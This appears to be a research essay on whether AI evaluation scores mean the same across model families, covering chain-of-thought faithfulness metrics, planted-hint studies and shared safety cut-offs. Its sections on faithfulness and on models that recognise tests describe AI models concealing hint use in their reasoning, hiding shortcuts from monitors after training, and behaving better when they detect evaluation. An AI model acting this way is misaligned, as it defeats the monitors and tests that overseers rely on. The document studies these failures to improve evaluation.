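| Model | Trained | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | .844 | .679 | .165 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | .801 | .608 | .193 |
| Gemma 3-4B | .763 | .603 | .160 |

Mistral has the highest score, but Qwen gains the most over its random version. The paper attributes the random models' scores to similarities between word representations, which have a stronger effect in Mistral because of its smaller vocabulary. Each model's random score therefore estimates its intercept, and subtracting it is a reasonable correction if the loadings are equal. With one random version per model, however, the difference between Qwen and Mistral is uncertain.

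### Removing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test whether this reasoning is faithful to what produced the answer by altering or removing it and checking whether the answer changes. They can also plant a hint in the question and, if the model follows it, check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

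In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used a simple version of the first method, measuring how often a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. They treated a high rate as a sign of unfaithfulness because the model did not seem to need the reasoning. In one family of proprietary models, the 13-billion-parameter model looked the most faithful.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the test on three other families. Unfaithfulness began to rise at about 1 billion parameters in Pythia and was apparently already rising by 7 billion in Llama 2, so the families had no common size at which models were most faithful.

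They also noticed that a weak model can give the same answer twice because it favours a certain letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, measured how often the model still chose the same letter, and divided the original score by that rate. After this correction, small models no longer looked especially unfaithful. But the corrected score closely followed accuracy (R² = .74), whereas the uncorrected score hardly did (R² = .025).

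The formula itself produces much of this link. Suppose that on four-option questions, a model either knows the answer, with or without reasoning, or guesses.

| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Guesses every time | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Knows half the answers | 62.5% | 25% | 2.5 |
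| Knows all the answers | 100% | 25% | 4.0 |

For every model except the one that always answers A, the corrected score is 1 plus three times the share of answers the model knows. None of the values in the table depend on what the models wrote. A model that knows an answer may still explain it honestly, so two equally faithful models can get different scores because one knows more answers.

Newer measures may avoid the link with accuracy but have a similar link with uncertainty. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relation between its unfaithfulness scores and accuracy. But its unfaithfulness score for the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty about that answer, with correlations from .33 to .80 across models and datasets. This could mean that models are less faithful when they are uncertain, or that the score partly measures uncertainty.

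### A metric that ranked two models the wrong way round

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break faithfulness into three properties. The reasoning should be sufficient to predict the answer, complete enough that the question adds nothing, and necessary, so that changing it changes the answer. One of their measures of necessity blocks the model's access to its reasoning and records how much the probabilities of the possible answers shift. Another uses gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the reasoning, compared with changes elsewhere in the text.

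The metrics were validated by comparing two models on difficult science questions, using only cases where a planted hint had changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B admitted following the hint 89.4 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3 per cent. The gradient-based metrics and the sufficiency measure ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the measure that blocked the reasoning ranked it as less faithful, by a statistically significant margin. A small p-value therefore shows that a metric responds to some difference between two models, which may not be the one it was meant to measure.

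Jia and colleagues do not identify the cause of the reversal. It may occur because the measure depends on the model's confidence. The measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers and blocking the reasoning lowers the probability of the chosen one by 30 percentage points. The divergence is .32 if the probability falls from 99 to 69 per cent, but .19 if it falls from 65 to 35 per cent. Jia and colleagues did find that a related metric, for completeness, depended strongly on how certain the model was.

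The validation is less informative about the metrics that got the order right, because a metric that measured nothing relevant would still have an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

### Planted hints and who admits using them

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used planted hints to compare 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. The six types of hint included a user's suggested answer and information that appeared to come from the grading system. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

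The acknowledgement rate has the same weakness as the hallucination rate, because each model's denominator contains only the cases where a hint changed its answer. Averaged over all the models, the rate was 53.9 per cent for users' suggestions and 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency. Two models could both have these rates for the two types of hint and still have different overall rates. If 80 per cent of the first model's cases involved users' suggestions and 80 per cent of the second's involved consistency, with the other type making up the rest, their overall rates would be 50 and 39 per cent. Reporting the rate separately for each type of hint would remove this difference.

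The type of hint can greatly affect a model's faithfulness score. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. In earlier work with the same six hint types that Young used, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent of hints overall. A single faithfulness score for that model would mean little without a description of the hints.

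Acknowledgement rates also depend on how acknowledgements are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For users' suggestions, agreement between methods was as low as .06 on the kappa scale, barely above chance. The rates also depend on which text the evaluator reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, though a short answer may leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

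These problems probably don't fully explain the 50-point range across the 12 models. But the mix of hints or the classification method could easily produce a ten-point gap between two models.

### When training changes what a score means

An evaluator who follows one model through training compares two groups, the model before and the model after. Training can change what a model does without changing what its reasoning mentions, or the reverse. Young cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

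For the reverse case, suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, while a monitor reads the reasoning and flags every shortcut it mentions. If the model mentions 90 per cent of its shortcuts before the penalty and 60 per cent afterwards, the monitor's alarms will fall by a third even if the model takes as many shortcuts as before. In the factor model, the loading has fallen during training, so the change in the score can't be read as a change in behaviour.

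Training intended to make reasoning more faithful carries a similar risk. Jia and colleagues tried methods that limit how much a model learns to skip the reasoning and go straight from question to answer, and measured faithfulness mainly with gradient-based metrics. Training that alters gradient flow might improve such a metric without making the reasoning more honest. Jia and colleagues therefore also checked behaviour, including whether models admitted using shortcuts, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on gradients.

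### How a formal invariance test could work

No published study appears to have used a multi-group factor model to test whether an interpretability score is invariant. The closest work examines reliability. Van der Ben and colleagues do so for SAEs, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, proposes a framework for checking the reliability of existing faithfulness metrics. An invariance test is possible in principle, because the definition of invariance that Sühr and colleagues took from Meredith applies to any measured variable.

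For faithfulness, the evaluator could treat each independently trained model as a respondent and each family as a group, with four indicators:

- the share of hint-driven answers in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint
- the share of answers that change when the evaluator inserts a mistake into the reasoning
- how sensitive the answer is to the reasoning, measured with gradients
- how well a separate model can predict the answer from the reasoning alone

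Every model would get the same questions, hints and judge. The evaluator would report each type of hint separately or give each a fixed weight. The equation for every indicator would include accuracy, so that a family's greater accuracy is not mistaken for lower faithfulness. Each indicator must use the same scale for all families, because standardising scores within each family would erase the differences the test is meant to detect.

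Without the accuracy terms, the configural model for two families and one trait has 4 degrees of freedom. Equating the loadings and then the intercepts adds 3 each. The test could easily fail at the configural level because the four indicators may not reflect a single trait, since Jia and colleagues treat sufficiency, completeness and necessity as logically independent. In that case, the evaluator should compare families on each property separately, which would require several indicators of each.

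The required sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose every indicator has a standard deviation of 1 and a loading of .7, and one indicator's intercept is half a standard deviation higher in one family. A test of that indicator's intercept needs about 43 independent models per family for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent level. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it needs about 270.

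Differences in loadings are harder to detect. If one indicator's loading is .7 in one family and .4 in another, its correlation with each of the other indicators is .49 in the first and .28 in the second. Detecting that change in one of these correlations takes about 260 models per family. Using all three correlations would reduce that number, but by less than a factor of three, because they all involve the same indicator.

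Young's study had at most two models from any family. Adding fine-tuned copies would help little, since they aren't independent respondents. The gradient measure also requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. For now, researchers could run the full test only on small models they train themselves, grouping them by training recipe instead of by developer.

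A check that takes fewer resources would use models whose faithfulness is known. For each family, a developer could train one version of a model to acknowledge every planted hint and another to conceal them all, and have people confirm that each does so. The concealing version's score estimates the intercept, and the difference between the two versions' scores estimates the loading. If the scores are .10 and .90 in one family and .30 and .80 in another, an ordinary model that scores .50 is halfway up the scale in the first family but 40 per cent of the way up in the second. This assumes that a model trained to conceal hints affects the metric the same way as one that omits them for other reasons, which the developer would have to check.

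## Whether one safety cut-off can serve many models

An evaluator who has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release usually needs a cut-off, a score that the model must reach. Setting a new one for every model is expensive. It is tempting to set it once, on models whose behaviour is well known, and to apply it unchanged to the next developer's model. The argument against doing so has four premises:

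1. A portable evaluation or monitor applies one cut-off to many models.
2. The cut-off has the same meaning for all of them only if models with equal trait levels have equal expected scores.
3. Equal expected scores at every trait level require scalar invariance, meaning equal loadings and equal intercepts.
4. Evaluators rarely test for scalar invariance, and it sometimes fails.

If the premises are true, using the same cut-off for a new model is unjustified until someone has tested or recalibrated it on that model, though the cut-off may still happen to be right.

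Suppose a benchmark scores models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer behaviour, and the pass mark is .80. The trait level that this demands is

required trait = (cut-off − intercept) / loading

In a model family with a loading of .8 and an intercept of .1, a model needs a trait level of .875 to reach an expected score of .80, the pass mark. In a family with the same loading but an intercept of 0, it needs a trait level of 1.0. A model with a trait level of .9 therefore passes in the first family, with an expected score of .82, but fails in the second, with an expected score of .72. To require a trait level of .875 in both families, the evaluator would have to lower the second family's pass mark to .70.

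### What a single cut-off requires

One cut-off can work without scalar invariance. A third family with an intercept of .275 and a loading of .6 also has an expected score of .80 at a trait level of .875, because the two families' lines happen to cross there. But an evaluator would have to measure both lines to know this, and the match holds only at that pass mark. A pass mark of .90 corresponds to a trait level of 1.0 in the first family and 1.04 in the third.

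Scalar invariance can also be too weak. A model passes or fails on its actual score, which includes noise. Suppose two models both have an expected score of .75, but the noise has a standard deviation of .03 in the first model's family and .08 in the second's. The first model reaches .80 about 5 per cent of the time and the second about 27 per cent. Sočan traces this point to Meredith, who concluded that comparing individuals requires strict invariance, which includes equal error variances. For refusal rates, even comparing averages requires strict invariance, as Tse and colleagues showed.

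The evaluator also has to infer the trait from the score. Equal scores can imply different expected trait levels if the families' averages differ, as in Sočan's earlier example, and he proves that unequal reliability has a similar effect. Suppose two families have the same average, and a model from each scores two trait units above it. If the trait accounts for 90 per cent of the score variance in one family and 70 per cent in the other, the models' expected trait levels are 1.8 and 1.4 units above average. The gap grows with the distance from the average, so it matters most for strict cut-offs that few models reach.

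### Whether comparisons need invariance at all

Some psychometricians deny that valid comparisons require measurement invariance. The subtitle of *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) calls measurement invariance rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology.

The statistical version of this objection starts from the assumption behind invariance, that two groups differ by the same amount on every item after adjusting for the items' loadings. Medical researchers do not assume this about treatments. A drug can help some patients more than others and still have a well-defined average effect. Likewise, if family B scores .10 higher than family A on one item and .04 lower on another, its average lead of .03 is still a fact about that two-item benchmark. If the benchmark is fixed, it does not matter that other items would have given a different average. And if the items that favour family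 B measure part of the construct, removing them makes the benchmark worse.

These critics also distrust the usual fixes. Partial invariance and alignment reduce the influence of items that differ between groups, so comparing families A and B may rely on different items than comparing A and C. Each method also assumes that the differences follow a pattern, such as a few large ones or many small ones, and a short test seldom provides enough data to tell which assumption is right.

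Much of this argument holds for comparing averages on a fixed benchmark. A cut-off needs more support, because what it indicates depends on the models used to set it. If a developer chose .80 because earlier models above that score caused few incidents, a well-defined average for a new family does not show that its models above .80 will also cause few. The critics accept a requirement of this kind, since they still want non-statistical evidence that items are equivalent, such as a check of the translation.

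Welzel and colleagues (2021) object on different grounds, drawing on research on values across countries. They argue that much non-invariance arises because response scales have a fixed top and bottom. When nearly everyone in a country answers near the top, the answers can't vary together much, so the correlations between items shrink even if people understand the questions in the same way.

Safety scores can have the same problem, since many models refuse nearly everything. Suppose a refusal item has a logistic curve with a discrimination of 1 in two model families. The refusal rate rises by .25 per unit of the trait in a family that refuses half the time, but by only .02 in one that refuses 98 per cent of the time. The item's loading in a linear factor model would therefore be about 13 times smaller in the more cautious family, although the item works identically in both.

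Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories already exist. In the example, an IRT model would recover the same discrimination in both families. The objection therefore counts against applying linear models to scores near the ceiling, but does not weaken the case for testing invariance.

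Welzel and colleagues also propose judging comparability by whether a score relates to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues answer that this check already assumes comparability, and they give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions. A similar problem can arise with a safety cut-off. Safety scores might correlate at −.6 with later incidents in each of two model families, while family B's scores are .1 higher at the same incident rate. Both families would pass the check, because adding a constant to scores does not change a correlation. But a cut-off of .80 would admit family B models with as many incidents as family A models that score .70.

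A third disagreement is about what a construct is. In a reflective model, which factor analysis assumes, the trait causes the answers. In a formative model, the items make up the construct and need not correlate, just as the prices of many goods make up a price index. Welzel and colleagues think that values are formative. Meuleman and colleagues find the theoretical case for this insufficient and object that it ignores how hard such measures are to validate. The formative reading is quite natural for harmful outputs, though. An AI model's total harm could be the sum of its harmful outputs in chemistry, cybersecurity and elsewhere, whether or not a single tendency causes them all.

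### Benchmarks that define their own target

If the score is not meant to measure a hidden trait, an evaluator does not need to argue for scalar invariance. A harmful-output rate of 5 per cent then means the same thing for every model: 5 per cent of a specified set of requests produce a harmful reply under specified conditions.

Chouldechova and colleagues make the idea precise by treating an attack success rate as an estimate of a specific quantity. A threat model defines that quantity without loadings or intercepts, by specifying what counts as success, how often each kind of harmful goal occurs, and the attack conditions, including the attacker's resources and information.

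This is a sound way to set a limit on stated behaviour, but the evaluator still has to show that the judge applies the success criteria accurately to each model. The evidence on judges showed that error rates can differ between models. When they do, differences in intercepts and loadings reappear in the judge's labels.

A benchmark's requests also have to resemble those the model will receive in use. Suppose half of them concern chemistry and half cybersecurity. Model A produces harmful replies to 2 per cent of the chemistry requests and 8 per cent of the cybersecurity requests, and model B's rates are the reverse. Both have an overall rate of 5 per cent on the benchmark. On a service where 90 per cent of harmful requests concern cybersecurity and the rest concern chemistry, model A's rate would be 7.4 per cent and model B's 2.6 per cent.

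Test conditions matter just as much, including which safeguards are switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. On a benchmark about evading screening, an early variant with the external biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, as did all variants with production safeguards. The same cut-off would therefore have led to opposite verdicts on "GPT-6.2 Astra", depending on which variant the evaluator received.

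A rate can be accurate and still describe something useless. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of benchmarks for AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of airline booking tasks. In the factor model, .38 is the intercept of the pass rate. On the view without traits, .38 is the pass rate itself, and the fault is in how the benchmark defines a pass.

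On this view, a score also supports no conclusion about behaviour outside the benchmark. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities the EU's AI Act is concerned with and found none that covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A low rate of harmful replies to other questions is evidence about these behaviours only if some common tendency underlies both, so an evaluator who makes that inference has to assume a trait again.

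### Failures that change few decisions

A failure of invariance can be statistically clear and still matter little. An effect size measures how large the failure is. *Classification Accuracy of Multidimensional Tests* (Lai and Zhang, 2021) describes one, dMACS, which gives the difference in an item's expected score due to non-invariance, in units of the item's standard deviation. If two model families have equal loadings on an item but their intercepts differ by .05, and the item's standard deviation is .25, dMACS is 0.2.

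An item's effect size does not show how many decisions would change, because differences on several items can add up or cancel, and their effect depends on the cut-off. Millsap and Kwok (2004) therefore developed selection-accuracy analysis, which counts right and wrong decisions. Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2017) provide a program for it in *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy*. Of the 79 articles they found that cited Millsap and Kwok and tested invariance on real data, only one had carried out the analysis.

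The analyst starts with each group's estimated loadings, intercepts, error variances and trait distribution, decides what share of the population each group makes up, and sets the cut-off. The factor model then implies how often test-takers fall above or below the cut-off on the score and on the trait. The analyst uses these proportions to calculate measures such as sensitivity, the share of truly qualified test-takers who pass, and specificity, the share of unqualified ones who fail. The analyst then repeats the calculation as if the items were invariant and compares the results.

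Lai and colleagues illustrate this with a four-item test that selects the top quarter of two groups of equal size. The table shows the results for the second group, which has the lower average trait level.

| What differs in the second group | Selected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9% | 63.8% |
| Three intercepts | 18.4% | 62.7% |
| Three intercepts and two loadings | 16.1% | 52.9% |

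In the second row, the intercepts differ by −.075, +.23 and −.265. These differences partly cancel, so the sum of the intercepts changes by only −.11, on a total score with a standard deviation of about 3.1. In the last row, the sum of the intercepts falls by .285 and the sum of the loadings falls from 2.4 to 2.0. The test then misses nearly half of the qualified people in that group.

Fit indices would not have reliably indicated these consequences. Lai and colleagues also reanalysed a depression questionnaire given to older people in China and the Netherlands. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the comparative fit index (CFI) by .014, slightly more than the usual limit of .01. One of the four items about positive feelings had an intercept of 1.54 in the Chinese sample and .68 in the Dutch one. If a clinic used those four items to find the 14 per cent of people with the fewest positive feelings,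 it would identify 45.6 per cent of the Dutch people who belong in that group, compared with 60.9 per cent if the items were invariant. The researchers offer this as an illustration, not an assessment of the questionnaire.

The same calculation applies to the safety benchmark at the start of this section. Assume that trait levels in every family have a mean of .80 and a standard deviation of .10, that the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of .03, and that a model is safe enough at a trait level of .875. The evaluator set the pass mark of .80 using a family with an intercept of .10.

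| Intercept of the new family | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | under 1% |
| .10 | 84% | 7% |
| .11 | 89% | 10% |
| .20 | over 99% | 59% |

A difference of .01 would rarely justify a new cut-off, even if it were highly statistically significant. A difference of .10 makes the cut-off nearly useless, because it either blocks most safe models or admits most unsafe ones. The best defense of a shared cut-off is therefore to accept that invariance sometimes fails and show that the failure is too small to matter. This requires estimates of the loadings and intercepts in the new family, so evaluators still need to look for differences and report their size.

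### Models that recognise the test

Whether a past result still applies depends on why invariance failed. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* presents invariance as a causal concept that researchers can represent with causal diagrams. On this view, a failure means that something other than the trait being measured influences the response. In a safety test, one such influence is whether the model realises it is being tested.

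Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut at some rate when it believes the task is real, and never when it recognises a test. Then

observed rate = rate when unaware × (1 − share of tests recognised)

The share of tests that a model mistakes for real tasks acts as a loading, and it can change from one generation to the next. If the older model recognises 20 per cent of the tests and the newer one 80 per cent, and both take the shortcut in 10 per cent of tasks they believe are real and never in tests they recognise, their observed rates are 8 and 2 per cent. With a limit of 5 per cent, only the newer model passes, although the two would behave identically in use.

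OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's November 2026 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). If this awareness suppresses bad behaviour, similar scores would hide a decline in alignment. If a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, an observed misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent implies a rate of 4 per cent in real tasks when it recognises half of the tests, and 10 per cent when it recognises four-fifths.

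A model might more often write that it is being tested without recognising tests more often, or it might recognise a test and behave as it always does. Runs with and without such remarks are also hard to compare, because the model may remark mostly on the least realistic tasks. A better check is to vary the realism of the task and see whether the behaviour changes.

An earlier OpenAI result shows how much awareness of being tested can explain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Critics of OpenAI's evidence note that Astra's reasoning discussed how it would be graded in about half of its attempts at a honeypot task, one with a planted opportunity to cheat. If the same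 was true here, and Astra otherwise behaved like Sol, its rate would have been about 24 per cent. A rate of zero therefore suggests either a real improvement or awareness that Astra almost never put into words.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in its change log that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The card also includes a simulation of deployment based on the company's own coding traffic. Such realistic tasks should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but the comparison between generations is sound only if the simulation is equally convincing to both models.

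### How official thresholds avoid part of the problem

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks, OpenAI applies the same thresholds to all its models, but these are levels of capability rather than benchmark scores. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three models, from the flagship Sol to the smaller Luna, as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. None of them reaches that level in AI self-improvement. OpenAI adapts the safeguards to each model's capabilities. The GPT-6.2 system card lists separate sets of evaluations for the "High" and "Critical" levels of biological capability.

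Under such a policy, nobody has to claim that .80 on one benchmark means the same for Sol as for Luna. Instead, the assessors' verdicts have to be comparable, so that two equally capable models receive the same one. A factor model cannot test this directly, but a developer could give assessors anonymised results from models whose capabilities are already well established and check whether the verdicts agree. Assigning the higher level in doubtful cases also adds a safety margin, though it leads to some unnecessary safeguards.

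The scores behind the verdict can still stop being comparable between model generations. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Running Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set compares them fairly if neither has seen the answers. But a cut-off from the old benchmark does not apply to the new set, and 20 items are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model solved 16 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 58 to 92 per cent.

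Caban proposes stricter standards of evidence for evaluations of AI agents. He would require agreement between raters of at least .67 for exploratory work, .70 for safety scoring and .80 for scores that decide deployment or legal compliance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Twenty-six of the 55 papers in his survey reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance, but he chose the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. His standard would be an improvement, but a cut-off for several developers' models would also need evidence about the raters' errors on each developer's models.

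### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| New calibration for each model | Labelled cases for every model and configuration | Whether the cases resemble real use |
| Separate scores by model family or type of harm | No single ranking or pass mark | How the separate scores compare |
| Anchor items | Evidence that the anchors work alike, and secrecy | Any bias that all the anchors share |
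| Published item-level results | Some risk of exposing the test | Effects too small to detect with few models |
| A wider safety margin | Safe models that fail | How large the differences between families can be |

Recalibration is most practical for monitors, because harmless traffic is plentiful. When a threshold is set for 5 per cent false alarms, the standard error of that rate is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 harmless cases and about 0.5 with 2,000. Estimating how many violations the monitor misses is harder, because it requires real violations by the new model. For a benchmark, recalibration requires independent evidence of how safe the new model is. An evaluator who lacks this evidence and instead adjusts the cut-off until the same share of each model family passes would erase real differences in safety.

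Evaluators also have little time to calibrate. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and updated configurations on 6 November, so a calibration on the first variant would have been out of date within two weeks. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

Reporting separate scores for each model family takes little work and avoids unsupported comparisons. Separate scores suit a developer who wants to know whether a model improved on its predecessor, if the test works the same way for both. They are less useful to a regulator that has to apply one rule to every company, because it still has to decide which score in one family corresponds to a given score in another.

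Anchor items can provide that link, but human experts would have to check the items and a sample of each model family's replies for a shared bias. The evaluator also has to keep the anchors secret and replace them once strong models pass them all, as happened with ExploitBench. Dropping every item that differs between families instead is risky, because Lai and Zhang note that a slightly biased item can contribute more to accurate decisions than an unbiased one that carries little information.

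If developers published each model's result on each item, outsiders could look for such differences themselves. A developer can keep the questions private by giving each item a stable code and a broad description, but outsiders could then detect an odd item without being able to explain it. Publishing these results costs little compared with running the benchmark. The analysis would still be limited mainly by the number of independently trained models.

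Of these remedies, only a wider margin can be used immediately for a family nobody has studied. If intercepts in other families might be as high as .20, the evaluator in the opening example has to raise the pass mark from .80 to .90 so that an expected score at the pass mark still implies a trait level of at least .875. Models in a family with an intercept of 0 would then need a trait level of 1.125 to reach the pass mark, so many safe models in that family would fail.

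The cut-off needs a much larger margin if models can tell when they are being tested. If a model might recognise 95 per cent of the tests and behave well in all of those, its observed failure rate must be below 0.25 per cent for its rate in real use to be below 5 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,200 independent runs without a failure. If the tests were harder to recognise, and the model recognised only half of them, about 120 runs would be enough.
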